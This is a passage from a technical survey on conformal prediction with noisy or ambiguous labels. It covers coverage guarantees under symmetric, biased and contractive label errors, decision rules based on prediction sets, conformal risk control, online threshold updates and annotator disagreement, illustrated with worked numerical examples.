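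Neural networks can also memorise wrong labels. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, avoid this by training only a linear classifier on the noisy labels, using image features that a network had learned without them. On the version of CIFAR-10N with 40% wrong labels, the classifier reached 95.7% accuracy on clean test images. With labels from a single annotator per image, it reached about 98.7%. A ResNet-50 trained in full on noisy labels got steadily worse as the noise increased.

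Zhu and colleagues also estimated how often the errors change which label is most likely. They trained one classifier on clean labels and another on the labels with 40% noise, then compared the predicted probabilities. They conjecture that the most likely label changes on no more than 4% of images. This is encouraging evidence about the boundary, but obtaining it required clean labels.

When noise may have changed the most likely label, no learning method can reliably recover it. Suppose the noisy labels may carry no useful signal on a share λ of inputs. Zhu and colleagues prove that every method trained only on noisy labels then has a worst-case excess error of at least λ(K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. With two classes, the first term is λ/2, the same as guessing on those inputs. Training as if the labels were clean gives an excess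 error of at most λ plus a similar shrinking term, so it is nearly optimal.

### Keeping the boundary is not enough

These results about learning do not extend to coverage when annotators mislabel one class more often than the other. Suppose 60% of infections of a certain kind are bacterial, and clinicians, to be safe, record half of the viral cases as bacterial. The noisy probability of "bacterial" is then 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. "Bacterial" is still the more likely label, so a classifier trained on these records makes the best possible prediction.

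If all scans are of this kind and the target is 75%, the HPS threshold is 0.2 and every set is {bacterial}. These sets cover 80% of the recorded labels but only 60% of the true ones. The errors leave the decision boundary unchanged but make the diagnosis look more certain than it is.

Cannings and colleagues give the exact condition for the boundary to survive, which can be stated simply in terms of how many labels the errors move. At an input where η is above ½, clinicians change a share ρ₁η of all labels from "bacterial" to "viral" and a share ρ₀(1 − η) from "viral" to "bacterial". The difference, ρ₁η − ρ₀(1 − η), is the net share of labels moved away from the more likely diagnosis, and it equals η − η̃.

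The boundary stays the same if this net share is less than η − ½. The net share must also be at least zero for a set containing only the more likely label to cover the clean label at least as often as the noisy one. Symmetric noise meets both conditions because its net share is ρ(2η − 1). The table shows the effects of other errors when η = 0.6, for sets that contain only the more likely recorded label.

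| Errors | Noisy probability of "bacterial" | Net share moved away | Noisy coverage | Clean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of both classes | 0.56 | 4% | 56% | 60% |
| 50% of viral infections | 0.80 | −20% | 80% | 60% |
| 30% of bacterial infections | 0.42 | 18% | 58% | 40% |

In the second row, the noise preserves the boundary but is not dispersive. In the third row, the noise changes so many labels that "viral" becomes the more likely recorded label, and the prediction sets contain the wrong label.

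Zhu and colleagues measure the usefulness of noisy labels by their relative signal strength. For two classes whose order the noise preserves, this is (η̃ − ½)/(η − ½). Under symmetric noise it equals 1 − 2ρ and cannot exceed 1, but in the second row it is 3. A higher value makes the boundary easier to learn because the more likely label stands out more clearly, but a value above 1 also means that sets calibrated on the noisy labels cover the true label too rarely.

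The user cannot detect this from the records. A noisy probability of 0.8 could also come from a clean probability of 0.9 and a symmetric error rate of 12.5%, in which case the set {bacterial} covers 90% of true labels instead of 60%. Annotators who default to the most plausible answer produce the dangerous kind of noise, which hides uncertainty about the true label. In the extreme case, an annotator always gives the same answer to the same input, and the labels show none of that uncertainty.

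The earlier correction that calibrates at error level rα still works because it needs only a lower limit r on the chance of a correct label at every input. In the example, r is 0.5, so a 75% target requires calibration at 87.5%. The threshold rises to 0.8 and every set contains both labels.

### More than two classes

With K classes, the equivalent of symmetric noise is uniform noise whose rate ε(x) may vary with the input. This noise is dispersive too, so sets of the most likely labels again cover the clean label at least as often as the noisy one. With ten classes, this holds even if almost 90% of the labels are wrong.

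Zhu and colleagues prove that no other kind of noise preserves the most likely label for every possible set of clean probabilities. Noise that is even slightly biased towards a wrong class makes that class more likely than the right one on some inputs where the probabilities are nearly tied. Such noise may still be harmless for a dataset whose classes are well separated.

When sets contain several labels, the noise must also preserve the order of the labels below the most likely one. Suppose the clean probabilities of three classes are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and annotators record half of the second class as the third. The noisy probabilities are then 0.5, 0.15 and 0.35. The most likely label and its probability are unchanged. But if all inputs are like this, an 80% target gives sets containing the first and third labels, which cover 85% of noisy labels and only 70% of clean ones. A good classifier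 is therefore not enough evidence that the sets are valid.

This problem disappears if the input completely determines the true label, because a set that contains the most likely label then always contains the true one. Zhu and colleagues show that the true label then remains the most likely recorded label exactly when annotators choose it more often than any single wrong label. For example, if annotators confuse blurred huskies with wolves but not with cats, their mistakes are harmless as long as "husky" remains the most common answer. The input may come close to determining the label for photographs of everyday objects, but this is less plausible for a diagnosis that the scan alone cannot settle.

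### What sets and probabilities allow a decision-maker to do

If the user could get a calibrated probability, it would be more useful than a prediction set. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) recall a standard result. When forecasts match the true frequencies, a user relying only on the forecast gets the highest average benefit by choosing the action that would be best if the forecast were exactly right. A prediction set does not contain enough information for this because, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out, it does not indicate which of its members are more credible.

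With noisy labels, however, the user can calibrate a forecast only to the recorded answers. In the scan example with symmetric errors, the probability of the more likely diagnosis is between 95% and 100% on clear scans and between 60% and 100% on unclear ones. Suppose the right treatment is worth 100 points, the wrong one 0, and a further test that settles the diagnosis 80, because it delays treatment. Treating at once is better on average only if the more likely diagnosis has a probability above 80%. The probability is above 80% on clear scans, but the user cannot tell whether it is on unclear ones.

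| Policy | Average benefit if the records have no errors | Average benefit if the more likely diagnosis is always true |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone for the more likely diagnosis | 88 | 100 |
| Treat clear cases, test unclear ones | 92 | 96 |
| Test everyone | 80 | 80 |

The best policy depends on which explanation is correct, and that cannot be determined from the noisy labels. Menon and colleagues prove a more general result for symmetric noise. If ρ(x) is the error rate at input x, the clean probability exceeds a cut-off t exactly when the noisy probability exceeds t + ρ(x)(1 − 2t). The error rate has no effect on this second cut-off only when t = ½. A doctor who wants to act on any disease risk above 20% must act when the noisy probability is above 26% where the error rate is 10%, and above 38% where it is 30%.

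Sets support a different kind of decision, in which a cautious decision-maker wants a benefit of at least some guaranteed amount with probability 1 − α. In the rule that Kiyani and colleagues consider, the decision-maker finds the worst result of each action over the labels in the set and chooses the action whose worst result is best. For the set {bacterial}, this means treating at once, with a guaranteed benefit of 100. For {bacterial, viral}, it means testing, with a guaranteed benefit of 80. Whenever the set contains the true label, the benefit is at least the guaranteed amount, so the guarantee holds with at least the probability of coverage. Kiyani and colleagues prove that no other rule has a better worst case if the decision-maker knows only the marginal coverage of the sets.

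This guarantee still holds under symmetric label noise because it requires only that clean coverage be high enough. A set may cover the truth more often than required, whereas a forecast must be neither too high nor too low. The extra caution can lower the average benefit. In the table, testing the unclear cases lowers it from 100 to 96 if the more likely diagnosis is always true.

The rule also ignores how bad the outcome is when the set omits the true diagnosis. Suppose the wrong treatment can kill, and its value is −1,000 instead of zero. Treating at once then has a higher average benefit than testing only if the diagnosis is more than 98.2% certain. A clear scan may fall short of that, but its set still contains only one label, so the cautious rule recommends treatment. If the diagnosis is 95% certain, treatment has an average benefit of 45, compared with 80 for testing.

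*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) addresses this by minimising the average loss under the worst distribution consistent with the coverage guarantee. In the scan example, 90% coverage allows the sets to miss the truth for 10% of all patients, and all of these patients could have clear scans. If the wrong treatment is worth zero, treating clear cases and testing the rest gives 0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 86 points, more than the 80 from testing everyone. If it is worth −1,000, the same policy gives −14, so testing everyone is better. The calculation uses only the coverage guarantee, so it too remains valid under symmetric noise of unknown strength.

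Sets designed for a particular decision may lose this protection. Kiyani and colleagues show that the best sets for their cautious decision-maker do not always come from thresholding a score. Because these sets depend on the benefits as well as the probabilities, they can include an unlikely label and leave out a more likely one. The proof for symmetric noise does not cover such sets, and calibrating them on noisy labels could push clean coverage below the target.

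## Do the results hold for numerical answers, other error measures and streams of data?

When a model predicts a number, such as a patient's age, rather than a class, conformal prediction returns an interval instead of a list of labels. Two scores are common. The residual score is |y − f(x)|/u(x), where f(x) is the model's prediction and u(x) is an estimate of its typical error, so the interval is f(x) ± q̂u(x). Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) starts from a model that predicts a lower and an upper limit. Its score is the distance by which y falls outside these limits, and calibration moves both limits by the same amount.

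The gap between clean and noisy coverage is still F(q̂) − F̃(q̂), so noise is again harmless if it makes the scores stochastically larger.

### Symmetric errors make the intervals too wide

Suppose the recorded value is Ỹ = Y + Z, where Z is the error. Einbinder and colleagues prove that clean coverage is at least 1 − α, for any score, if three conditions hold at every input:

- The true values have a symmetric distribution with a single peak.
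- The error is symmetric around zero and independent of the true value.
- The interval contains the median of the true values.

For a given input and an interval from a to b, an error of size e that is equally likely to be positive or negative moves some values from just below b to above it, and some from just above b to below it. The median is at or below b, so true values are at least as common at any distance below b as at the same distance above it. At least as many values therefore leave the interval at b as enter it there. The same is true at a, so the interval contains the recorded value no more often than the true one.

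This comparison holds the input fixed, so the size of the error may vary between inputs in any way. For example, readers may misjudge blurred scans by years and sharp ones by months. But at a given input, the error must not depend on the true value.

If the true values and the label errors are both normal with the same standard deviation, and the model predicts the mean exactly, a 90% interval calibrated on recorded values is 41% too long and covers 98% of true values. If the label errors are half as large, the interval is 12% too long and covers 93%.

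In the 2022 preprint, Einbinder and colleagues proved this for CQR only when the errors also have a single peak. The 2024 article drops that requirement, but its appendix also replaces symmetry with a mean of zero, which is not enough. Suppose the true values are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, and the error is −1 for 90% of them and +9 for the rest. The error averages zero, but the interval from −1.1 to 0 contains 90% of the recorded values and only half of the true ones.

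The result can also fail without the single peak. If the true value is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the error is also −1 or 1, half of the recorded values are 0. A narrow interval around 0 then covers 50% of recorded values and no true ones.

### Biased and contractive errors

Suppose an instrument reads one unit too high for every patient, and the true values at each input are normal with a standard deviation of 1. A model trained on the readings also predicts one unit too high. Its residuals on new readings are centred on zero, so calibration at a 90% target gives an interval of ±1.64 around the biased prediction, which covers only 74% of true values. If the model learned from correct values and only the calibration readings are biased, the residuals are larger, so calibration widens the interval to ±2.28, which covers 98% of true values.

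Contractive noise pulls the recorded values together, as when a rater avoids the ends of a scale. Einbinder and colleagues analyse the case Ỹ = βY with β between 0 and 1, using the residual score with u(x) = 1 and a model that predicts the mean recorded value exactly. If μ is the mean true value at an input, the model predicts βμ. At a threshold t,

- the interval contains the recorded value when Y lies within μ ± t/β,
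- it contains the true value when Y lies within βμ ± t.

The second range is the first with both ends multiplied by β. If the first range includes zero, the second lies inside it, so clean coverage cannot exceed noisy coverage. The first range includes zero when t is at least β|μ|, which is why Einbinder and colleagues state the result for sufficiently high coverage targets. If the true values have a symmetric distribution with a single peak at μ, the result holds for any target, because the second range is shorter than the first and no better centred on μ. For example, if the true values are normally distributed with μ = 0 and β = 0.8, a 90% target gives 81% clean coverage.

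A weaker guarantee holds for biased errors, as long as they are independent of the true value. If the density of the true values changes by at most κ per unit, clean coverage is lower than noisy coverage by at most κ times the average interval length times the average size of the error. For normal values with a standard deviation of 1, κ is 0.24, so if intervals average 3.3 in length and errors average 0.1 in size, clean coverage is at most eight percentage points lower.

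### Experiments with numerical labels

Einbinder and colleagues compared several kinds of error on simulated data with 100 input features and occasional large outliers. They trained a quantile random forest on 8,000 noisy examples, calibrated CQR on 2,000 more and tested it on 5,000 clean ones. They set the target coverage at 90% and repeated the experiment 50 times.

| Error | Clean coverage |
|---|---|
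| Normal, or symmetric with heavy tails | Above target |
| Skewed, with a mean of zero | Above target |
| Always positive, with heavy tails | Below target |
| Moves each value up to 50% further from the mean | Above target |
| Moves each value up to 50% closer to the mean | Below target |

When the model was trained on clean data instead, the contractive errors still pushed coverage below the target, but the positive errors no longer did, as in the instrument example.

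They also used a collection of photographs, each rated from 1 to 10 by about 200 people. They treated the average of all a photograph's ratings as its true value and the average from ten randomly chosen raters as the noisy one. They trained a network on 34,000 photographs and calibrated it on 7,778. With both scores, calibrating on the ten-rater averages gave wider intervals than calibrating on the true values, and coverage above 90%. The experiment favours this result because ten raters chosen at random are right on average. It does not test cases where the available raters are systematically harsher than the rest, or all avoid extreme ratings.

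### Estimating the threshold without the noise

When symmetric errors make the intervals too long, a user who knows the distribution of the errors can shorten the intervals. In *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise*, Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer extend the trace formula for class-dependent noise to numerical answers. They assume that the recorded value is the true value plus an error, that the error has a known distribution, such as a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that it does not otherwise depend on the input.

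For a threshold q, let M(ℓ, y) be the density of examples whose true value is y and whose interval contains ℓ. An interval covers the true value when it contains y, so clean coverage is ∫ M(y, y) dy, the continuous version of a trace. Replacing true values with recorded ones blurs M along y according to the error distribution. Deconvolution undoes this blur and replaces multiplication by the inverse noise matrix.

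The algorithm starts from the uncorrected threshold and lowers it in steps of 0.05. At each step it sorts the recorded values into narrow bins, removes the blur numerically and estimates clean coverage. It returns the last threshold before the estimate falls below the target. It has no safety margin or finite-sample guarantee.

They tested it on models that predict age from chest X-rays and from hand scans. They measured ages in standard deviations and added normal errors with σ = 0.2 to the calibration labels. The table shows average interval length and clean coverage at a 90% target.

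| Calibration | Chest X-rays | Hand scans |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.58 (90.0%) | 0.66 (90.1%) |
| Noisy labels, no correction | 0.95 (96.1%) | 0.94 (94.1%) |
| Corrected, assuming σ = 0.15 | 0.71 (91.5%) | 0.79 (90.8%) |
| Corrected, assuming σ = 0.20 | 0.67 (90.6%) | 0.74 (90.1%) |
| Corrected, assuming σ = 0.25 | 0.60 (88.5%) | 0.60 (89.7%) |

Overstating the noise is again the dangerous mistake, although a 25% error in σ lowers coverage by at most 1.5 percentage points here. The reported interval lengths need some caution because they don't seem to match the thresholds. For a fixed model, the average length is proportional to the threshold, yet on the hand scans the corrected threshold with the right σ is less than 1% above the clean one, while the reported length is 12% greater.

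They also propose a way to estimate σ from a model trained on noisy labels. The model predicts a variance for each input, which combines the real uncertainty with the noise. The real uncertainty should be close to zero for the easiest images, so they estimate σ² as the average of the lowest 1% of predicted variances. The estimates of σ were 0.205 when the true value was 0.2 and 0.314 when it was 0.3, and coverage was 90.0% and 90.5%. The method is a numerical version of anchor points, so it too overstates the noise if even the easiest images have some real uncertainty.

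### Controlling other kinds of error

Coverage treats every miss alike, which is a poor fit when an answer has many parts. A photograph may contain several objects, and finding four of five is better than finding none. Conformal risk control replaces coverage with the average of any loss that is at most B and never increases as the prediction set grows. A parameter λ controls the size of the sets, and the user picks the smallest λ for which

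(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration example i. The average loss on a new example is then at most α, if the examples are exchangeable. The extra B allows for the worst possible loss on the new example. Even with no losses in the calibration set, this requires n ≥ B/α − 1, as *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) notes. For B = 1 and α = 0.1 that is nine examples, the same as for ordinary coverage.

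A common choice is the false-negative rate, the share of the true labels that the set omits. If annotators miss objects or add ones that are not there, the method controls this rate for the recorded labels only. Einbinder and colleagues state that the clean rate is also at most α under four conditions:

- The input determines the true labels.
- Annotators misrecord each label with probability below one half.
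- The number of recorded labels for a given input never varies.
- The set contains the labels that annotators are most likely to record.

These conditions are not quite sufficient. Suppose every photograph shows three objects and annotators always record two of them, omitting the most conspicuous object 20% of the time and each of the others 40% of the time. A prediction set containing only the conspicuous object misses two thirds of the true labels, so its clean false-negative rate is 67%. It contains one of the two recorded labels 80% of the time, so its recorded false-negative rate is 1 − 0.8/2 = 60%. Calibration at α = 0.6 would therefore accept this set, although its clean rate is above 60%. The published proof cancels two terms that differ when annotators omit some labels more often than others.

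The result does hold if annotators always record at least as many labels as there really are, even if the number varies. True labels are more likely than false ones to be recorded, so the set contains either all the true labels or only true labels. If it contains all of them, the clean rate is zero. If it contains c of the k true labels and nothing else, it contains at most c of the recorded labels. At least k labels are recorded, so the recorded rate is at least 1 − c/k, which is the clean rate.

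Omissions are therefore the main concern, particularly when annotators overlook the same objects that the model ranks low. Einbinder and colleagues asked nine people to label 117 photographs from COCO, which covers 80 kinds of object, in under 30 seconds each. On average they missed 1.25 labels per photograph and added 0.5 wrong ones. The sets calibrated on 105 of these photographs still kept the false-negative rate on clean labels at or below every target tested. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single small group of annotators.

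Einbinder and colleagues' other test with human errors used CIFAR-100N, in which workers mislabelled 40% of photographs among 100 classes, or 25% among 20 broader ones. They joined the photographs in groups of four, so each combined image had up to four labels. Calibration on 2,000 noisy images kept the false-negative rate on clean labels within the target at every level. In this dataset, a wrong label nearly always replaces a right one, so the number of labels per image rarely falls.

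### Outlining objects in images

In segmentation, the label marks every pixel that belongs to an object, such as a polyp in an image of the colon. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) describes a prediction set that contains every pixel whose predicted probability exceeds a cut-off, which calibration chooses to control the false-negative rate. Einbinder and colleagues prove that calibrating with noisy labels still controls this rate for clean labels if three conditions hold: the set contains the most likely pixels, the noise flips every pixel in an image with the same probability below one half, and the true pixel labels and the flips are all independent of one another given the image. Equal flip probabilities rule out the problem with conspicuous objects.

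The protection can require very large prediction sets. Suppose a polyp fills 10% of an image and the labels of 10% of all pixels flip. Half of the pixels labelled as polyp are then background. To contain 90% of the pixels labelled as polyp, the set needs the whole polyp and 80% of the background.

In tests on polyp images, pixel labels were flipped with 10% probability, either independently across the image, in the same way but with two whole rectangles flipped as well, or only within one rectangle. With 500 calibration images, the false-negative rate measured against clean labels stayed within the target in all three cases. None of these kinds of noise resembles the most likely human error, which is to draw the outline too tightly. That error removes pixels at the edge, where the model is probably also least certain.

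### Smooth losses

For numerical labels and a loss that varies smoothly, the error only needs a mean of zero and independence from the true value. Suppose the second derivative of the loss with respect to y always lies between κ₁ and κ₂. If the average loss on recorded labels is α, Einbinder and colleagues show that

α − ½κ₂Var(Z) ≤ clean average loss ≤ α − ½κ₁Var(Z).

The proof expands the loss around the true value. The first-order term is proportional to the noise and averages to zero, leaving a term proportional to the square of the noise. For squared error, both limits on the second derivative are 2, so the clean loss is exactly the noisy loss minus the variance of the noise. For any convex loss, the lower limit κ₁ is at least zero, so the clean loss cannot exceed the target.

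The bound does not apply directly to coverage, because the coverage loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the ends of the interval, so Einbinder and colleagues apply it to a smooth approximation of that loss. On data simulated from a distribution with two peaks, the approximate loss on clean labels exceeded its target but stayed within the bound.

### Declining to answer

A model may also abstain when it is unsure. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) calibrate how confident a language model must be before it answers a multiple-choice question, so that at most 10% of its answers are wrong. They report that the method "degrades gracefully" under label noise, but wrong labels make some correct answers look like mistakes. With 10% of labels flipped, even a perfect model appears to get 10% of its answers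 wrong, which is already the limit.

Some classifiers return an empty set to signal that an input belongs to no known class. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (Barreto de Farias and de Castro, 2025) tests one with random errors in the training labels and a 95% coverage target. On simulated data with two classes, coverage on the known classes stayed stable up to about 40% noise, but the share of unfamiliar inputs that received an empty set dropped sharply as noise rose from 0 to 10%.

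### Updating the threshold as data arrive

When data arrive one example at a time, their distribution may change, and a threshold from last month's calibration set may no longer work. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts after every example. In the version that Xi and colleagues study, the new threshold is

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(missₜ − α),

where missₜ is 1 if the set omitted the label and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. At a 90% target, a miss raises the threshold by 0.9η and a hit lowers it by 0.1η, so the threshold can settle only if about one set in ten misses.

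The guarantee holds without any assumption about the data. Summing the updates over T steps shows that the number of misses differs from αT by (q_{T+1} − q_1)/η. If scores lie between 0 and B, the threshold cannot move far outside that range, because every set contains all labels when the threshold is above B and no labels when it is below 0. The long-run miss rate is therefore within (B + η)/(ηT) of α. With B = 1, η = 0.05 and 10,000 steps, that is about 0.2 percentage points.

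The same argument applies to the recorded labels when they are noisy. Einbinder and colleagues point out that if the expected clean loss is at most the expected noisy loss at every step and every input, the long-run clean loss stays within the target. Their results for dispersive noise therefore carry over. In a test on depth maps from driving scenes, they added independent normal errors to every pixel and used a related method to update the intervals. The share of true depths that the intervals missed stayed within the target.

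Xi and colleagues show that, under uniform noise, the excess coverage settles at the value given earlier for a fixed threshold, with the set size now averaged over the stream. A longer stream therefore does not remove the excess. Even an untrained network gave coverage close to the 90% target.

### A loss that averages out the noise

Adaptive conformal inference is a form of gradient descent on the pinball loss. For a threshold τ and a score s, this loss is α(τ − s) when τ is above s and (1 − α)(s − τ) when it is below, and its average is smallest when τ is the 1 − α quantile of the scores. Xi and colleagues replace it with a robust pinball loss:

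[loss at the noisy score − ε × (average loss over the scores of all K labels)]/(1 − ε).

As in NACP, the subtraction removes the contribution of the random labels. At every threshold, the robust loss and its slope have the same averages as the clean loss and its slope. This amounts to replacing missₜ in the update by

[missₜ − ε(1 − |Cₜ|/K)]/(1 − ε),

where missₜ refers to the recorded label and |Cₜ| is the size of the set. With 100 classes, ε = 0.2 and sets of three labels, a recorded miss counts as 1.01 misses and a recorded hit as −0.24. The threshold then settles where the sets miss 27.4% of recorded labels, the same point that NACP finds from a fixed calibration set.

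Xi and colleagues prove that the gap between the long-run miss rate and α shrinks at a rate of 1/√T with noisy labels, compared with 1/T with clean labels. Their guarantee also holds only with high probability, because an unlucky run of label errors can push the miss rate further from α. For ε = 0.15, a step size of 0.05 and 10,000 steps, the bound limits the gap to about 6.6 percentage points with 95% probability. The gaps in their experiments were far smaller.

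They tested the method on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with simulated uniform noise. The table gives the ImageNet results for the HPS score, a ResNet-18 network, ε = 0.15 and a 90% coverage target.

| Step size | Loss | Distance from target coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Standard | 5.8 points | 571 |
| Constant | Robust | 0.3 points | 347 |
| Decreasing | Standard | 8.1 points | 448 |
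| Decreasing | Robust | 0.1 points | 39 |

With a constant step size, the robust loss corrects the coverage but still produces very large sets. The HPS scores of implausible labels cluster just below 1, so a single step of 0.05 can add hundreds of them to the set. Sets that are too large at some steps then offset those that are too small at others. Shrinking the steps over time avoids this, but the method then reacts more slowly if the data change.

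Averaged over four scores, the robust loss with decreasing steps reduced the sets from 171 labels to 13. The figure of 171 understates how much ignoring the noise enlarges the sets, because sets that cover 90% of recorded labels must average at least 333 labels here. The uncorrected APS sets averaged only 48 labels and had clean coverage of about 98%, which implies that they covered only about 84% of recorded labels.

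The method needs the noise rate ε. Xi and colleagues report that an estimated rate also improved the results, but they say their main limitation is the restriction to uniform noise with a known rate.

### When only the feedback is wrong

*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) drops both restrictions. The algorithm receives only a report of whether each set contained the true label, and these reports may be wrong in any pattern. The paper's bound on how far coverage can be from the target depends mainly on the imbalance between false reports of a miss, which raise the threshold, and false reports of a hit, which lower it. If each report is wrong with probability p, false reports of a miss are more common, because most sets contain the true label. At a 90% target, true coverage settles at about 94.4% when p = 5%, but once p exceeds 10%, the threshold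 keeps rising even after every set contains all the labels.

One of the two remedies ignores reports that must be false, such as a miss when the set contained every label. The other also occasionally returns a full or empty set, for which the correct report is known, and uses the reports on those sets to estimate how often reports are wrong. On CIFAR-100, both brought coverage back to the target with much smaller sets, without requiring p in advance.

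Wang and colleagues list annotation noise among the causes of wrong feedback, but these remedies suit transmission errors better. If the feedback comes from comparing the set with a wrong label, a full set still contains that label and an empty set still omits it, so the feedback on such sets is always correct. The algorithm would then estimate the noise as zero and leave the threshold uncorrected.

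## What if annotators disagree because no single label is true?

The guarantees so far assume that each input has one clean label, even if nobody observes it. Some tasks have no such label. Whether a comment is offensive depends on who reads it, and two people can prefer different summaries of an article without either being wrong. A skin condition does have a correct diagnosis, but confirming it may require an invasive test, and dermatologists who see only photographs may still disagree no matter how many are asked. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) describes such disagreement as often "irresolvable".

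If four in ten annotators dissent, they may be careless or may hold a different view, and we can't tell which from the votes alone. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) therefore does not assume that disagreement is either signal or noise. Most datasets resolve disagreement with a rule. ImageNet uses the majority vote, while COCO counts an object as present if any of eight annotators marked it. Some editions of a textual reasoning benchmark dropped the examples on which annotators disagreed. Conformal prediction then covers whatever label the rule produces.

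### Ten annotators who split 6 to 4

Suppose six of ten people call a comment "offensive" and four call it "acceptable". Suppose also that every comment in the collection splits 6 to 4 one way or the other, and that a model predicts these shares exactly. The majority label then has an HPS score of 0.4 and the minority label 0.6. A 90% target could refer to any of three things:

- **The majority label.** Calibrating on majority votes gives a threshold of 0.4. Every set contains one label, which is always the majority's.
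- **A randomly drawn annotator's label.** The single-label sets cover only 60% of these. Calibrating on one random vote per comment raises the threshold to 0.6, and every set contains both labels.
- **The whole distribution of opinion.** A set of labels cannot express this, because {offensive, acceptable} could equally describe a 5–5 split. The output must be a range, such as "50% to 75% of people would call this offensive", which is correct if it includes the true share.

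Stutz and colleagues call the first two voted coverage and aggregated coverage. If a set contains the majority label, its voted coverage at that input is 100%, but its aggregated coverage is the share of annotators whose label it contains. Calibrating on majority votes therefore tends to leave aggregated coverage below the target. The CIFAR-10H experiment had the opposite result because it calibrated on single annotators' labels and treated the majority vote as the truth.

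A small panel may also misrepresent the wider population. If 45% of people would call a comment offensive, at least six members of a ten-person panel will do so 26% of the time. Small panels can hide disagreement too. If 80% of people would choose one label, three annotators will all agree 52% of the time. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) warns that estimates of disagreement from few annotations are biased.

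### Calibrating on sampled labels

To reach a target for aggregated coverage, Stutz and colleagues propose Monte Carlo conformal prediction:

1. For each calibration input, turn the annotations into a probability for every label. If each annotator chose one label, use the shares of the votes.
2. Draw m labels at random from these probabilities.
3. Compute the scores of all mn drawn labels and set the threshold to the ⌈(1 − α)m(n + 1)⌉-th smallest.

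With 1,000 inputs, ten labels each and a 90% target, the threshold is the 9,009th smallest of 10,000 scores.

For m = 1, the method is ordinary conformal prediction on randomly drawn votes, and aggregated coverage is at least 1 − α. It needs only one annotator per input, because a vote from a randomly chosen annotator has the same distribution as a vote from a new one. But the threshold depends on which labels are drawn. Drawing more labels from several annotators' votes reduces this variation.

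With m ≥ 2, each calibration input appears several times and the test input only once, so the examples are no longer exchangeable. The guarantee falls to 1 − 2α. To see why, take one drawn label per calibration input and define the p-value of a candidate label as

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the candidate's)/(n + 1).

By the rank argument, the test label's p-value is at most t with probability at most t. The m draws give m p-values, and the method includes a label if their average p̄ exceeds α. The function g(p) = max(0, 2 − p/α) is convex and decreasing, and it is at least 1 when p ≤ α. For α up to one half, therefore,

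P(p̄ ≤ α) ≤ E[g(p̄)] ≤ (1/m) Σⱼ E[g(pⱼ)] ≤ ∫₀^{2α} (2 − t/α) dt = 2α.

In the experiments, coverage was close to 1 − α. This is expected with many independent examples, because the pooled scores follow the same distribution as scores drawn one per input.

Stutz and colleagues also give a version that guarantees coverage of at least (1 − α)(1 − δ). It uses a second part of the calibration set to estimate the distribution of the averaged p-values, and δ is the chance that the estimate's error exceeds a margin. With 500 inputs in that part and δ = 0.01, the margin is 7.3 percentage points, so a 90% target leads to about 97% coverage.

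*Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (Walls, Barry and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the largest of the m p-values. This is the same as building a separate prediction set from each round of draws and returning every label that appears in any of them. Each set has coverage of at least 1 − α, so their union does too, but the union is larger than a typical single set.

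### Skin conditions

Stutz and colleagues tested their method on photographs of 1,949 skin cases with 419 possible conditions. Each dermatologist gave a ranked list of plausible diagnoses. A first choice counted 1, a second ½, a third ⅓ and so on. The totals, scaled to add up to 1, served as the label probabilities. The target coverage was 73%, close to the 72.6% of cases in which the classifier's top three included the condition with the highest total.

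Calibrating on that condition alone gave aggregated coverage of only 62%. Monte Carlo calibration with ten labels per case reached 73% on average over 100 random splits, and the average set grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions. The smaller sets sometimes omitted serious conditions, including melanoma, that experts considered plausible. The formal guarantee with ten labels is only 1 − 2 × 0.27 = 46% coverage.

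The sets also depend on the weights. Counting a second choice as ¼ instead of ½ would change the distribution that they cover.

Expert opinion can also differ from the probability of disease. If 70% of dermatologists call a type of lesion benign but biopsies show that half of these lesions are melanoma, the set {benign} covers 70% of opinions but only 50% of biopsy results. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee coverage for the true label distribution because they never observe labels drawn from it.

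### Whose opinions do the sets cover?

Annotators may also hide their doubts. Walls and colleagues asked astronomers to sort 1,256 images of radio galaxies into three classes, and collected an average of 4.7 labels per image, including the original ones. Several astronomers said they chose the class "FRII" whenever an image was too coarse to classify. Ambiguous galaxies therefore received nearly unanimous labels, which is contractive noise. Walls and colleagues suspect this made the threshold too low, but they have no true labels to check against. The sets can still cover the label of another astronomer with the same habit. Walls and colleagues suggest asking annotators how confident they are to recover the hidden uncertainty.

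In this experiment, the size of a prediction set was a poor guide to disagreement among the astronomers, as its correlation with the spread of their labels was only 0.30. This was partly because the calibration set was small, with about 157 images. Raising the coverage target from 84% to 85% turned many single-label sets into sets of two or three labels.

Aggregated coverage can hide poor coverage for one group of annotators, just as marginal coverage can hide poor coverage for one class. If the sets always contain the labels of a group that makes up 80% of annotators, but contain the other group's labels only half the time, aggregated coverage is still 90%. In content moderation, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) computes conformal scores for individual annotators to find patterns in where the model diverges from them. A user who knows the groups could calibrate a threshold for each one and apply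 the highest, which guarantees the target coverage for every group but makes the sets larger.

### Partial labels

Sometimes an annotator only narrows the answer down, for example to "eczema or psoriasis". Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues study this kind of feedback in *Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision* (2022). Let W be the set of labels the annotator leaves open, and assume that it always contains the true label.

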